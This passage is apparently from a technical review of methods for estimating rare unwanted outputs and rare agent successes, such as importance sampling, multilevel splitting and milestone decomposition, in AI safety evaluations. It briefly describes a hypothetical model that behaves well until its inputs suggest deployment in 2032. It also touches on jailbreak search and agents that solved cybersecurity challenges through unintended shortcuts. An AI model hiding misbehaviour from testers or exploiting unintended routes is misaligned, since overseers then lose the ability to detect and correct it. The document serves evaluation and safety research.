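The methods in the previous section keep the query fixed and let the model's output vary. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, do the reverse. Their model always writes the token with the highest score, so a given input always produces the same output, and the input varies instead. They specify a distribution D of inputs, choose a target token t, and ask how often t comes out on top:

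p = Pr(the model's top token is t), for an input drawn at random from D.

This event is much simpler than a dangerous action, and a filter could easily block any single token. Its advantage is that p has an exact definition and, if the model is small enough, brute-force sampling can check the estimate. All the language model experiments below measure unwanted outputs from small models, not rare success at a hard task.

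### Why estimate a rate without finding a bad input

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. ARC's main concern is that inputs that are rare in testing may become common later, because people start using the model differently or someone searches for them. A deployed model may also receive far more inputs than it did in training.

The hardest case is a model that behaves well only while it sees signs of a test. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that acts normally until its inputs suggest the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, a tester would have to write documents that could pass as being from 2032, but a capable model may notice that a forged date clashes with other details.

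Hilton suggests randomising the details that the tester can't guess, such as the name of the president, so that a tiny fraction of the documents is convincing by chance. The tester doesn't have to find these documents. For example, three neurons might each respond to a different sign of the date, and the model might misbehave when all three fire. An estimator that looks inside the network could detect this and work out roughly how often all three would fire, without needing an input that triggers them all. The developer could then train the model to lower the estimate.

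SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits, provides a cleaner example. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is computationally infeasible, so any method that has to find one will estimate the probability as zero. But we can easily estimate the probability that a random input produces the string by treating the output as random, which gives one in 2²⁵⁶.

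Someone in Hilton's audience asked why we should expect to learn much about inputs an adversary chooses from the probability under an ordinary distribution. Hilton replied that adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them, also depends on someone thinking of plausible situations, but wasn't sure this was a good answer. The objection seems right about the number, since we can't infer the rate in 2032 from a rate of one in a billion on randomised documents. That rate may still show that the bad behaviour exists, but only if catastrophe is defined so strictly that a harmless model would never meet the definition by accident, as Wu and Hilton point out.

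### Two searches over inputs

Wu and Hilton tested two forms of importance sampling. Both draw inputs from an altered distribution and reweight them, as described for outputs in the previous section. Both also use the gradient to estimate how much the target token's score, or *logit*, would change if the token at a given input position were replaced.

The simpler search treats each position separately. It makes a token more likely at a position if the gradient suggests that the token raises the target's logit. The gradient depends on the rest of the input, so the search updates the probabilities 256 times, drawing 256 inputs each time. It can't represent combinations of tokens, such as when the target has the highest logit only if the last two tokens match.

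The second search takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and using the gradient to suggest replacements. Like the Markov chains in the previous section, it accepts or rejects each change by a rule, which here biases the walk towards high logits in a way the evaluator can correct for. The method of suggesting replacements comes from a technique for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Wu and Hilton note that any such attack can become an estimator if the evaluator can calculate the weights needed to correct for its bias.

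### Extrapolating from activations

The alternative to searching is *activation extrapolation*. The evaluator runs the model on ordinary random inputs, records its activations (the numbers computed inside the network), fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often the model would output the target under that distribution. This method can give an estimate even if the model doesn't output the target on any of those inputs.

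The simplest version fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. It hardly helped because, as Hilton explains, the middle of the distribution was a poor guide to the tails, the part that matters.

*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) did better. For each of 65,536 random inputs, it records the vector of 512 activations from which the model calculates its logits. It then whitens these vectors, transforming them so that the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the whitened space, it looks for the shortest vector that would give the target the highest logit, and splits every recorded vector into a part *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*.

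QLD then pairs every a with every b. The 65,536 records give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the fraction of these that produce the target. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. If a and b contribute equally to producing the target, the method needs only about 1/√p inputs to estimate a probability p, or roughly 32,000 when p is one in a billion. If the result depends on a alone, pairing it with different values of b gains nothing.

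The pairing is valid only if a and b are independent. Whitening only makes them uncorrelated, so an extreme a could still tend to come with an extreme b. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more inputs, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the two searches, because more data couldn't correct the error from assuming independence.

### How the methods ranked

The three test models were transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python fragments, random English words and random Spanish words. They finalized the methods using four distributions before trying the other four, and got similar results on both sets.

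To get the reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about 65,000 model runs. With that many runs, naive sampling would produce less than one success on average, even for the most likely of these tokens.

The table gives their typical errors as factors, converted from squared errors on a logarithmic scale. A value of 5 means estimates were typically about five times too high or too low.

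| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Search by separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Random-walk search | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

On average, both searches beat QLD at every model size, and the random walk did best on the largest model. Wu and Hilton attribute the random walk's result to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. Its error varied widely between input distributions. On the four-layer model, it was typically off by a factor of 2.7 on lists of the form "A for American, R for Return" and by a factor of 9 on Spanish tokens.

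An evaluator shouldn't expect to do this well in practice. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with a·xᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c for each method and distribution to fit the known rates of the other tokens. An evaluator estimating the unknown rate of a rare event would have no known rates to fit.

ARC still expects methods that analyze the model's internals to perform best eventually, and has turned to simpler networks with random weights, which have no structure from training. Hilton reports that for a one-layer network with random inputs, a calculation that used no sampling outperformed sampling. Trained models will be much harder because the calculation would have to find and use whatever structure training created.

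### Multilevel splitting

A different way to reach rare inputs is to approach them in stages. Kahn and Harris developed this idea in the 1950s to study how particles pass through matter, as Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, recount. It requires a score S that rises as an input gets closer to the event, and a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L*, where reaching L* means that the event has occurred. Then

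Pr(S ≥ L*) = Pr(S ≥ L₁) × Pr(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(S ≥ L* | S ≥ the level before).

Each factor can be large enough to measure with a modest sample, even when the product is tiny.

The evaluator starts with a population of random inputs, called particles, and scores them. The median score becomes the first level. The evaluator discards the particles below it and copies the survivors until the population is back to its original size. Each particle then makes a series of small random moves, and the evaluator rejects any move that would lower its score below the current level. These moves spread the copies out over the inputs that pass the level. The process repeats until a level reaches L*, and the estimate is the product of the fractions that survived.

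In 2001, Au and Beck used this kind of random movement in a method called *subset simulation*, which engineers still use. A version that chooses its levels from the scores during the run is called *adaptive multilevel splitting*. Cérou and Guyader proved that, with many particles, the adaptive version is as precise as one with the best possible levels set in advance.

Suppose there are 1,000 particles and the better half survives at each of 20 levels. The estimate is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If the particles at each level were independent, each level would add (1 − 0.5)/(1,000 × 0.5) = 0.001 to the squared relative error. Twenty levels add up to 0.02, so the relative error is √0.02, or 14%. Naive sampling needs about 50 million runs to reach the same error. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes ten more levels and raises the error to 17%.

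The compute required depends on how many moves each particle makes between levels. With ten moves, the whole procedure takes about 190,000 model runs, while naive sampling takes more than 250 times as many. With 900 moves, it takes about 17 million runs, and most of the advantage is gone unless each move uses much less compute than a full run.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) used splitting to estimate the fraction of inputs for which an image classifier violates a required property. Formal verification tries to prove that no violation exists, but if the proof fails, it doesn't give the rate of violations, as splitting does. If splitting finds no violation, however, this is only statistical evidence that none exists. ARC points out that splitting on a language model still has to find an input that triggers the behaviour.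 It would therefore fail on the SHA-256 example.

### What makes splitting fail

The 14% figure assumes a score that reflects partial progress. If a six-digit combination lock clicks each time a digit is right, splitting can work through it one digit at a time, with a probability of one in ten at each stage. But if the lock gives no sign until it opens, every wrong code has the same score, so there are no intermediate levels and splitting is no better than guessing.

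Text often gives little sign of partial progress towards a rare output, because changing one token can change the output completely or not at all. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies subset simulation to prompts by moving through continuous vectors and rounding to the nearest tokens. If the model answers deterministically, the score stays constant across whole regions of the vector space and then jumps.

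A score can also be misleading. If one of two routes to the event scores low until just before the event, the early levels will remove most of the particles that would have taken that route. The estimate is then usually too low, as it is when an importance sampling proposal misses a route.

The other danger is that the particles fail to spread. If the procedure rejected every move, all 1,000 particles would be copies of the best original input after about ten halvings. Usually it accepts some moves, but the particles may remain so similar that 1,000 of them carry only as much information as perhaps 50 independent ones. The formula would still give an error of 14%. Adding particles helps, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples at each level can make the estimate very inaccurate. But more particles won't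 recover a route whose inputs consistently score too low to be kept.

### Splitting on activations

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids the jumps in text by moving through the model's activations, which vary continuously. It uses Wu and Hilton's models, input distributions and reference rates.

They ran 65,536 random inputs, recorded the activations near the end of the network and whitened them. They then fitted a distribution, called the prior, to these activations. The prior treats the 512 coordinates as independent and models each with a Student-t curve, which resembles a normal curve but gives extreme values more probability. The score is the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so no other token has a higher logit than the target when the score is at least zero.

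The splitting run uses 2,000 particles and keeps the best 40% at each level. Between levels, each particle makes 900 small moves, which drift towards activations that are common under the prior. Each move requires only the last step of the model's calculation, so it takes far less compute than a full run. Even so, one estimate takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as the searches over inputs.

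Before comparing the methods, Parulekar and Liu corrected an error in the public code for QLD. Wu and Hilton had mentioned minor bugs in the same part of the code and didn't expect them to matter, but the correction improved QLD's results. Parulekar and Liu also scored every method without the fit to known answers. Scored this way, both searches over inputs did worse than QLD, because they often found no input that produced the target and so gave an estimate of zero.

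QLD's estimates were mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens, while splitting's were centred closer to the truth but more widely scattered. When high and low estimates were penalised equally, splitting clearly beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. The tie was due entirely to the hexadecimal inputs, where splitting did very badly. Averaged over the other seven distributions, splitting's loss on the two-layer model was 19, against 52 for QLD.

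Splitting's advantage is concentrated among the rarest tokens. For tokens with rates above about one in two million, QLD did better on the two-layer and four-layer models. The smallest reference values are also the least reliable. At a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce about four successes, so the reference has a relative error of 48%. Splitting still did better on all three models for tokens with 50 to 200 successes, so noise in the references doesn't explain its advantage.

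### The fitted prior

Splitting on activations estimates how often the model outputs the target under the fitted prior, which may differ from how often it does so on real inputs. The prior could have the wrong tails or miss dependencies between coordinates. It could also assign probability to activations that no text can produce, which is a problem for QLD too.

Parulekar and Liu tested this with 12 target tokens on hexadecimal inputs and counted how many estimates were at least a thousand times too low. Fewer degrees of freedom give heavier tails.

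| Prior for each coordinate | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, 5 (the default) | 1 of 12 |
| Student-t, 10 | 6 of 12 |
| Normal | 11 of 12 |

The one failure also disappeared with five degrees of freedom when the coordinates could take extreme values together. The choice made little difference on the two other distributions they tried.

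They had chosen the default using tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which ordinary sampling can measure. An evaluator could do the same, and it is probably the best approach available. But priors that give similar estimates for events that common can differ by a factor of a thousand on rarer ones, so choosing a tail is an extrapolation, much like choosing a prior after a hundred failed attempts.

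Repeating the run doesn't expose the problem. When Parulekar and Liu ran splitting five times for each of a set of tokens, the results for a given token typically varied by less than 30%. Across tokens, the standard deviation of the errors was between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude. Checks on the random moves also found nothing wrong, even in runs whose estimates were far too low. An evaluator who saw five similar results and good diagnostics could easily conclude that the estimate was accurate.

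### When missing a danger costs more than a false alarm

The best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a rate than to overestimate it. Write p for the true rate and e for the estimate. Wu and Hilton's main measure was the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1,

which is zero when the estimate is exact. It depends only on the ratio of the two, so being wrong by a factor of ten costs the same at one in a billion as at one in 100,000. It punishes low estimates much more than high ones, and an estimate of zero costs infinity, which is why they needed the fit.

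Parulekar and Liu proposed a more general loss:

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to e.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. At α = 1.5 the penalties are about equal, and a larger α penalizes underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows the loss for various errors when ε is negligible.

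| Error in the estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

At α = 2, one estimate that is a thousand times too low adds as much to the loss as about 170 estimates that are a thousand times too high. Splitting produces a few very low estimates, which account for most of its average loss. QLD tends to overestimate, so it mostly avoids these large losses, and the ranking of the two methods reverses.

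| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | about 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

These losses are large. All the true rates lie between one in a billion and one in 100,000, so a guess of one in ten million for every token is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, and its loss at α = 1.5 never exceeds about 16. Splitting's average loss was higher than that on all three models. The guess relies on knowing the range of the answers, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. Still, the comparison shows that the values of the raw estimates can't yet be trusted, even if they help show which tokens are rarer.

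A low loss at α = 2 also doesn't mean that a method is informative. An estimator that assigned every token a probability of 1 would never have a loss above about 20, so its loss would be lower than splitting's on every model. QLD's overestimates aren't a deliberate safety margin either. Their size varies from token to token, and QLD's losses on the two larger models show that it sometimes gives very low estimates too.

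The two searches over inputs had average losses of roughly 84,000 to 538,000 at α = 2, but these figures reflect the choice of ε more than accuracy. At the value Parulekar and Liu used, an estimate of zero incurs a loss of about 3,000 if the true rate is one in a billion and about 30 million if it is one in 100,000. When they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the comparison between splitting and QLD changed little, but the losses of the two searches fell steeply as ε grew.

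The choice of loss affects which estimate is best to report, even for an evaluator who is honest about the uncertainty. Suppose the evidence makes a rate of one in a billion and a rate of one in 100,000 equally likely. At α = 1.5, the best estimate is one in ten million, halfway between the two rates on a logarithmic scale. At α = 2, it is their ordinary average, about one in 200,000, which is 50 times higher.

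The second answer is usually the relevant one for a release decision. If the model will receive a billion inputs from this distribution, multiplying by the average rate gives about 5,000 expected bad outputs, while using the logarithmic midpoint would give 100. A loss that treats both kinds of error equally is reasonable for comparing methods, but when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, almost all of the expected harm comes from the higher rates.

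### From single tokens to longer tasks

An agent's success depends on thousands of tokens and on replies from its tools, so no single set of activations determines it. Splitting itself may be easier to apply to agents. An evaluator could save the state of a promising run and continue several copies from there. The copies would spread out without any special moves, because the model picks its words partly at random. However, it is difficult to find a score that identifies promising runs early on a task the model almost never completes. Google DeepMind's milestone method, which also multiplies conditional probabilities, relies on people to define the intermediate steps.

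## Google DeepMind's milestone and expert best-of-N methods for agent tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools, such as a command line. Software carries out the model's commands and returns the results until the agent finishes or reaches a limit. Breaking into a network can take dozens of steps, and one mistake can ruin the run. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes 1.2% of its runs. At 90% per step, it completes 12%. An evaluator who makes 20 full attempts with the weaker agent has a 79% chance of seeing no success. With no successes, the evaluator can't tell how close the weaker agent is to the stronger one.

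Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for estimating small probabilities of success at agent tasks in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The *milestone method* divides a task into stages and measures the agent's success at each. If the agent can't complete even the separate stages, *expert best-of-N* has a person guide it and uses the amount of help to estimate the agent's chance of succeeding alone. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both methods on tasks with measured success rates in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). Both methods underestimated those rates, and the estimates from expert best-of-N were nearly useless. The study is relevant to dangerous tasks because it measured success at multi-step tasks rather than unwanted outputs, but its tasks were harmless and most were not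 hard for the agents.

### Multiplying the pass rates of milestones

The milestone method assumes that the agent must reach n milestones, M₁ to Mₙ, in a fixed order. The probability of completing the task is then

p = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

This is a form of multilevel splitting in which people choose the levels. To measure each factor, the evaluator starts the agent from a state in which the earlier stages are already complete. Phuong and colleagues took these states from a human-written solution. Højmark and colleagues instead picked a random run in which the agent had passed the previous milestone, and continued it with its remaining message allowance.

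Suppose a task has five milestones and the agent passes each 20% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. With 100 runs per milestone, each factor has a squared relative error of 0.8/(100 × 0.2) = 0.04. The squared relative error of the product is 1.04⁵ − 1 = 0.217, so its relative error is 0.47. If the evaluator makes 500 full runs instead, the relative error is 2.5, and the chance that none succeeds is 85%. Matching the milestone method's precision would take about 14,400 full runs.

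For the same total number of runs, the milestone method is more precise only when success is rare. With two equally hard milestones, the overall success rate must be below about 11%. The method's runs are shorter, though, because each covers only one stage.

The error of 0.47 is also correct only if the runs at each stage are independent. If only two runs pass the first milestone, all 100 runs at the second must start from one of those two states. One of them might have almost no messages left, or contain a mistake that causes problems later. The measured pass rate then depends heavily on which two runs passed, and the usual error bar doesn't include this source of variation.

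If no run passes one of the milestones, the product of the pass rates is zero, even though 100 failures in a row are compatible with a pass rate of almost 3%. Phuong and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian estimate with a Beta prior on each milestone's pass rate. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the posterior mean pass rate after s passes in n runs is (a + s)/(a + b + n), and multiplying these means gives the estimate for the task. Højmark and colleagues note that this reduces to the simple product when a and b are zero.

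The prior hardly matters when the agent passes each milestone many times. In the example above, a uniform prior changes the estimate from 0.00032 to 0.00037. But if the agent fails all ten runs at each of the five milestones, the uniform prior gives an estimate of four in a million, and the Jeffreys prior gives one about twenty times lower. Dividing the task into more milestones also changes the estimate. Before any runs, a uniform prior on every milestone implies an average success rate of 3% for a task with five milestones and 0.1% for the same task with ten.

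### Converting an expert's help into a probability

In expert best-of-N, the model writes N possible continuations at each step. The evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gives to each, and an expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to bring the agent closer to the goal. The run then continues from that choice.

If the expert picks the continuation ranked i, the method counts this as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. In information theory, pointing out an option with probability q takes −log₂(q) bits, and the method assigns rank i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). The top-ranked continuation gets 1/2, the next 1/6, then 1/12, and over an endless list these add up to 1. Converting the total number of bits back into a probability gives

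estimate of p = ∏ 1/(iⱼ(iⱼ + 1)),

where iⱼ is the rank of the choice at step j. If the expert picks ranks 1, 2 and 1 in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2, or about 4%.

The method can underestimate an agent's success rate because no factor can exceed one half. Even if the agent never makes a mistake, the expert's choice of the top continuation counts as one bit of help, which halves the estimate at every step. Over 20 steps, an agent with a true success rate of 100% gets an estimate of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

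Changing the conversion from bits to probability can't solve this problem. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Each extra step adds a bit but hardly changes the agent's chance of success. With enough extra steps, the easy task has the same bit count as a hard one, and no formula can convert the same number of bits into two different success rates.

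Viewed as importance sampling, the method uses the wrong weights. The correct weight for a step is the probability that the model takes it alone divided by the probability that the guided process chooses it, and a rank doesn't provide that ratio. The expert could instead mark every useful continuation and pick one of them at random, and the evaluator could use the fraction marked useful as the factor for that step. If all 16 continuations were useful, the factor would be 1. But the expert would have to read all 320 continuations in a 20-step run, and the estimate would still leave out runs in which the agent takes a step the expert rejects and later recovers.

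Expert guidance is still useful for finding out what a model can do. It works on tasks with no clear milestones. It can also uncover a successful route that the agent would almost never follow by itself, but it doesn't measure how rare that route is.

### Ten tasks with measured success rates

Højmark and colleagues built ten tasks in which each stage depends on the result of the one before, a structure that should suit the milestone method. They adapted four from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, including one that involves calculating how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. The other six include a scavenger hunt through a series of folders with a puzzle in each. They tested GPT-4o on six of the ten tasks and the older GPT-3.5 on the other four.

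For each task, Google DeepMind made 100 full runs and 100 runs per milestone. Both used the same prompt, which told the agent to submit intermediate answers at set points. They scored the full runs in two ways. Strict scoring required a correct answer at every milestone, in order, while outcome scoring required only a correct final answer. For expert best-of-N, they used three guided runs per task, with 16 continuations at each step. They left failed guided runs out of the average, which can only have raised the estimates.

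| Task | Strict success rate | Outcome success rate | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 1% | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 20% | 25% | 17.6% (23.2%) | 0.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 27% | 29% | 24.8% (32.8%) | 1.7% |
| Debugging program | 30% | 40% | 36.4% (45.2%) | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa | 38% | 48% | 31.7% (39.8%) | 1.7% |
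| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 79% | 39.2% (47.7%) | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 91% | 55.6% (64.9%) | 0.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 66.6% (75.3%) | 13.8% |
| Food sales | 73% | 95% | 76.9% (84.4%) | 5.5% |
| Double then double | 96% | 96% | 95.2% (96.6%) | 0.4% |

Under strict scoring, the milestone estimates were good. The measured rate was inside the estimated interval for nine tasks. The one exception, the agent script task, may be due to chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs.

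Under outcome scoring, the milestone estimate was too low on every task, and the measured rate was above the upper limit on seven. Two of these misses, on the marathon and Collatz tasks, are weak evidence because the measured rate was less than two percentage points above the limit and had a standard error of about four points. The other five are hard to explain by chance.

Most of the underestimates were by a factor of two or less, which might be acceptable for a rare event. But on the agent script, the only task where success was rare enough for an evaluator to need such a method, the outcome success rate was about thirty times the estimate. That factor is very rough because it depends on three successes, but an agent with a true rate at the upper limit of 0.3% would have only about a 0.4% chance of succeeding three or more times in 100 runs. A single task can't show whether the milestone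 method is usually this inaccurate when success is rare.

Expert best-of-N gave estimates that were far too low throughout, and it didn't rank the tasks correctly by difficulty. In the doubling task, the agent submits 1, then doubles it repeatedly, and succeeds 96% of the time. The estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight top-ranked choices in a row would give. The estimate for the agent script task, which the agent almost always fails, was twice as high.

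### Routes that the milestones leave out

The milestone formula counts only runs that pass every milestone in the prescribed order, so it leaves out any other way of reaching the goal. In the scavenger hunt, about 42% of the successful runs didn't meet this strict standard. Some of these runs may only have skipped an intermediate submission, but others may have solved the task in a way the evaluator hadn't planned.

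Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to be worse in realistic work. Someone debugging a large program can often fix several faults in any order, so a fixed sequence of milestones excludes many good solutions. Adding milestones to a long task makes the estimate more precise but can also increase the bias. If a fifth of otherwise successful runs bypass each milestone, an estimate with five milestones includes only about a third of the successes, and one with twenty includes about 1%.

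Agents sometimes find routes their evaluators didn't intend. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 hard cybersecurity challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google's experts judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and counted both as solved. An evaluator who measured only the planned stages would have missed those two successes.

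The best milestones are therefore conditions that every successful run must meet. "The agent has the administrator's password" is better than "the agent has cracked the password file", because the agent might find the password in an email. Evaluators can also look for alternative routes in the transcripts. *DoVer* (2025), a method for debugging multi-agent systems, uses a language model to check each run against at most five milestones and note any different path the agents tried. This helps find common alternatives, but a route that appears once in 10,000 runs will probably not be in the transcripts.

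### Starting from a human solution

Restarting from a human-written solution can cause the opposite error. A person's solution leaves tidy files and correct notes, and the agent may learn from it how to approach the next stage. The agent's own successful runs are likely to be messier, with false starts in the transcript and fewer messages left in the allowance. Suppose the agent passes the next milestone 40% of the time from the human's state but 10% of the time from its own. The measured probability for that milestone is then four times too high, and if the same happens at four milestones, the final estimate is 256 times too high.

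A human solution could also make the agent do worse, for example if it uses tools the agent handles badly. And an agent that gets through a hard early stage by itself may have found a plan that also helps it later. Højmark and colleagues restarted only from the agent's own runs, so their results don't show how large any of these effects are.

Some indirect evidence comes from mathematics. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a model eight attempts at each milestone of a problem, then eight at the whole problem. If all eight attempts at the whole problem fail, the model gets a description of the milestones, and if it still fails, their correct answers as well. Models solved some problems only with this help, even though they could solve the separate milestones. This suggests that finding the route to a solution is a separate skill, and an agent doesn't need it when a human solution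 has already put it on the right route.

However, part of that gap may arise because the milestones' success rates multiply. A model that passes each of five milestones half the time would solve the whole problem only 3% of the time, even if it always knew which steps to take, and it would fail all eight attempts 78% of the time.

The product formula is more reliable when every step is of the same kind and the sequence of steps is known. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the success rate on single steps to predict whether a system will complete a very long disk-moving puzzle. The prediction is possible because the error rate per step stayed nearly constant as the number of disks grew. Even then, the rate must be known very precisely. If any error is fatal, a system that makes an average of one error per million steps completes a million steps 37% of the time,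 while a system that averages one error per 100,000 steps does so about once in 22,000 runs. The stages of a cyberattack have much less in common than the moves of a puzzle, so an evaluator has to measure each stage separately.

### Branching runs without fixing the route

More recent work continues agent runs from intermediate states, but often for training. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) takes failed runs, returns to an earlier step and tries new continuations, so that the model can learn by comparing failures with successes. The method favours later steps, which ordinary runs rarely reach, and steps from which the agent still has a good chance of recovering. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also resamples intermediate states, for tasks where success is rare.

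The share of successes among such branches is not the agent's overall success rate. If the agent reaches a state in one run in 50 and succeeds in 30% of the continuations from there, that route contributes 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. An evaluator could use the same software to estimate p, but would have to record how likely the agent was to reach each starting state.

Weighted ensemble sampling keeps this record. Højmark and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it might improve on the milestone method. With agents, milestones could be used to decide which runs to copy, and a run could still succeed without reaching them.

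Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them after an hour, when four have broken into the first machine and 96 haven't. The evaluator then continues 50 runs from each group, using copies of the four leading runs. Those copies share a total weight of 0.04, so each has a weight of 0.0008. The 50 runs from the other group share a total weight of 0.96, so each has a weight of 0.0192. If five of the leading runs finish the task, they add 0.004 to the estimate. If one run from the other group finishes by a shortcut that bypasses the first machine, it adds 0.0192, and the estimate becomes 0.0232.

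The milestone method would have given 0.004, because it stops following runs that miss the milestone. The weighted version includes the shortcut, and its estimate is unbiased. But the estimate can still be imprecise, since most of it depends on one run in this example.

Liu and colleagues tested weighted ensemble sampling on single responses to fixed prompts, not on agent runs. The gain was modest. In one test, a small story-writing model continued an innocent opening, and the rare event was a toxic story. The best versions of the method needed about half as many samples as naive sampling. The reference probability of a toxic story, about 0.0000124, is rough because it comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million.

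The method's efficiency depended heavily on how it grouped the partial stories. When it grouped them by how toxic the text already was, it needed about 2.6 times as many samples as naive sampling. A story that will turn toxic may look innocent at first, so early toxicity scores predicted the ending poorly. The best versions grouped early text by the model's internal activations and switched to the toxicity score later. Grouping agents by milestones could fail in the same way if the decisions that lead to success come well before any visible progress.

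Copying an agent's run is also difficult in practice, because the evaluator must copy the files, running programs and state of every machine the agent has touched. This is possible in a simulated network, but nobody can return a live website to an earlier state or undo an email exchange with a real person.

### How Google DeepMind later tested for cyberattack skills

Google DeepMind's later cyber tests still divide attacks into stages but don't multiply the results for each stage to get an overall probability. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and records of past incidents, to assemble a set of typical attacks. It then looks for the stages that attackers find hardest, since AI help would matter most there. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google asked experts what each stage of several major attacks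 had cost and how much of the work AI might automate.

The tests used naive sampling. Google made 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the older set, which test single skills such as exploiting a known weakness. The earlier Gemini 2.5 models solved six. A newer set of 13 challenges simulates whole attacks with several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model had passed its early warning threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level.

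Counting a challenge as solved after one success makes the test more sensitive to rare abilities, but it also makes the count depend on the number of attempts. A model with a 1% success rate on a challenge has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. The same applies to the 13 whole attacks, where even 200 failures at a challenge would not rule out a 1% success rate.

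## Predicting success over many attempts from a few

An evaluator who can run only 100 attempts per task may need to know what a model would achieve with 10,000. Across a set of tasks, the model will succeed often at some, occasionally at others and never at the rest. This pattern can help the evaluator estimate how many of the unsolved tasks the model would solve with more attempts.

The quantity to forecast is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. Jailbreak researchers call it the *attack success rate* at N attempts, or ASR@N.

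### Measuring pass@k directly

Suppose c of n attempts at a task succeed. Putting the observed rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used an unbiased formula from earlier work on code generation:

1 − (n − c choose k)/(n choose k).

This estimate of pass@k is the fraction of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain at least one success. With two successes in 100 attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is 19.1%, while using the observed success rate of 2% in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^10 gives 18.3%.

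The formula works only when k is no larger than n, the number of attempts per task, because a group of 10,000 cannot be drawn from 100 attempts. For larger k, the evaluator has to extrapolate. When k equals n, the estimate is crude, because there is only one group and each task scores either 0 or 1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the exact variance of the estimate for one task and shows how to add the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

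### Why a set of tasks follows a power law

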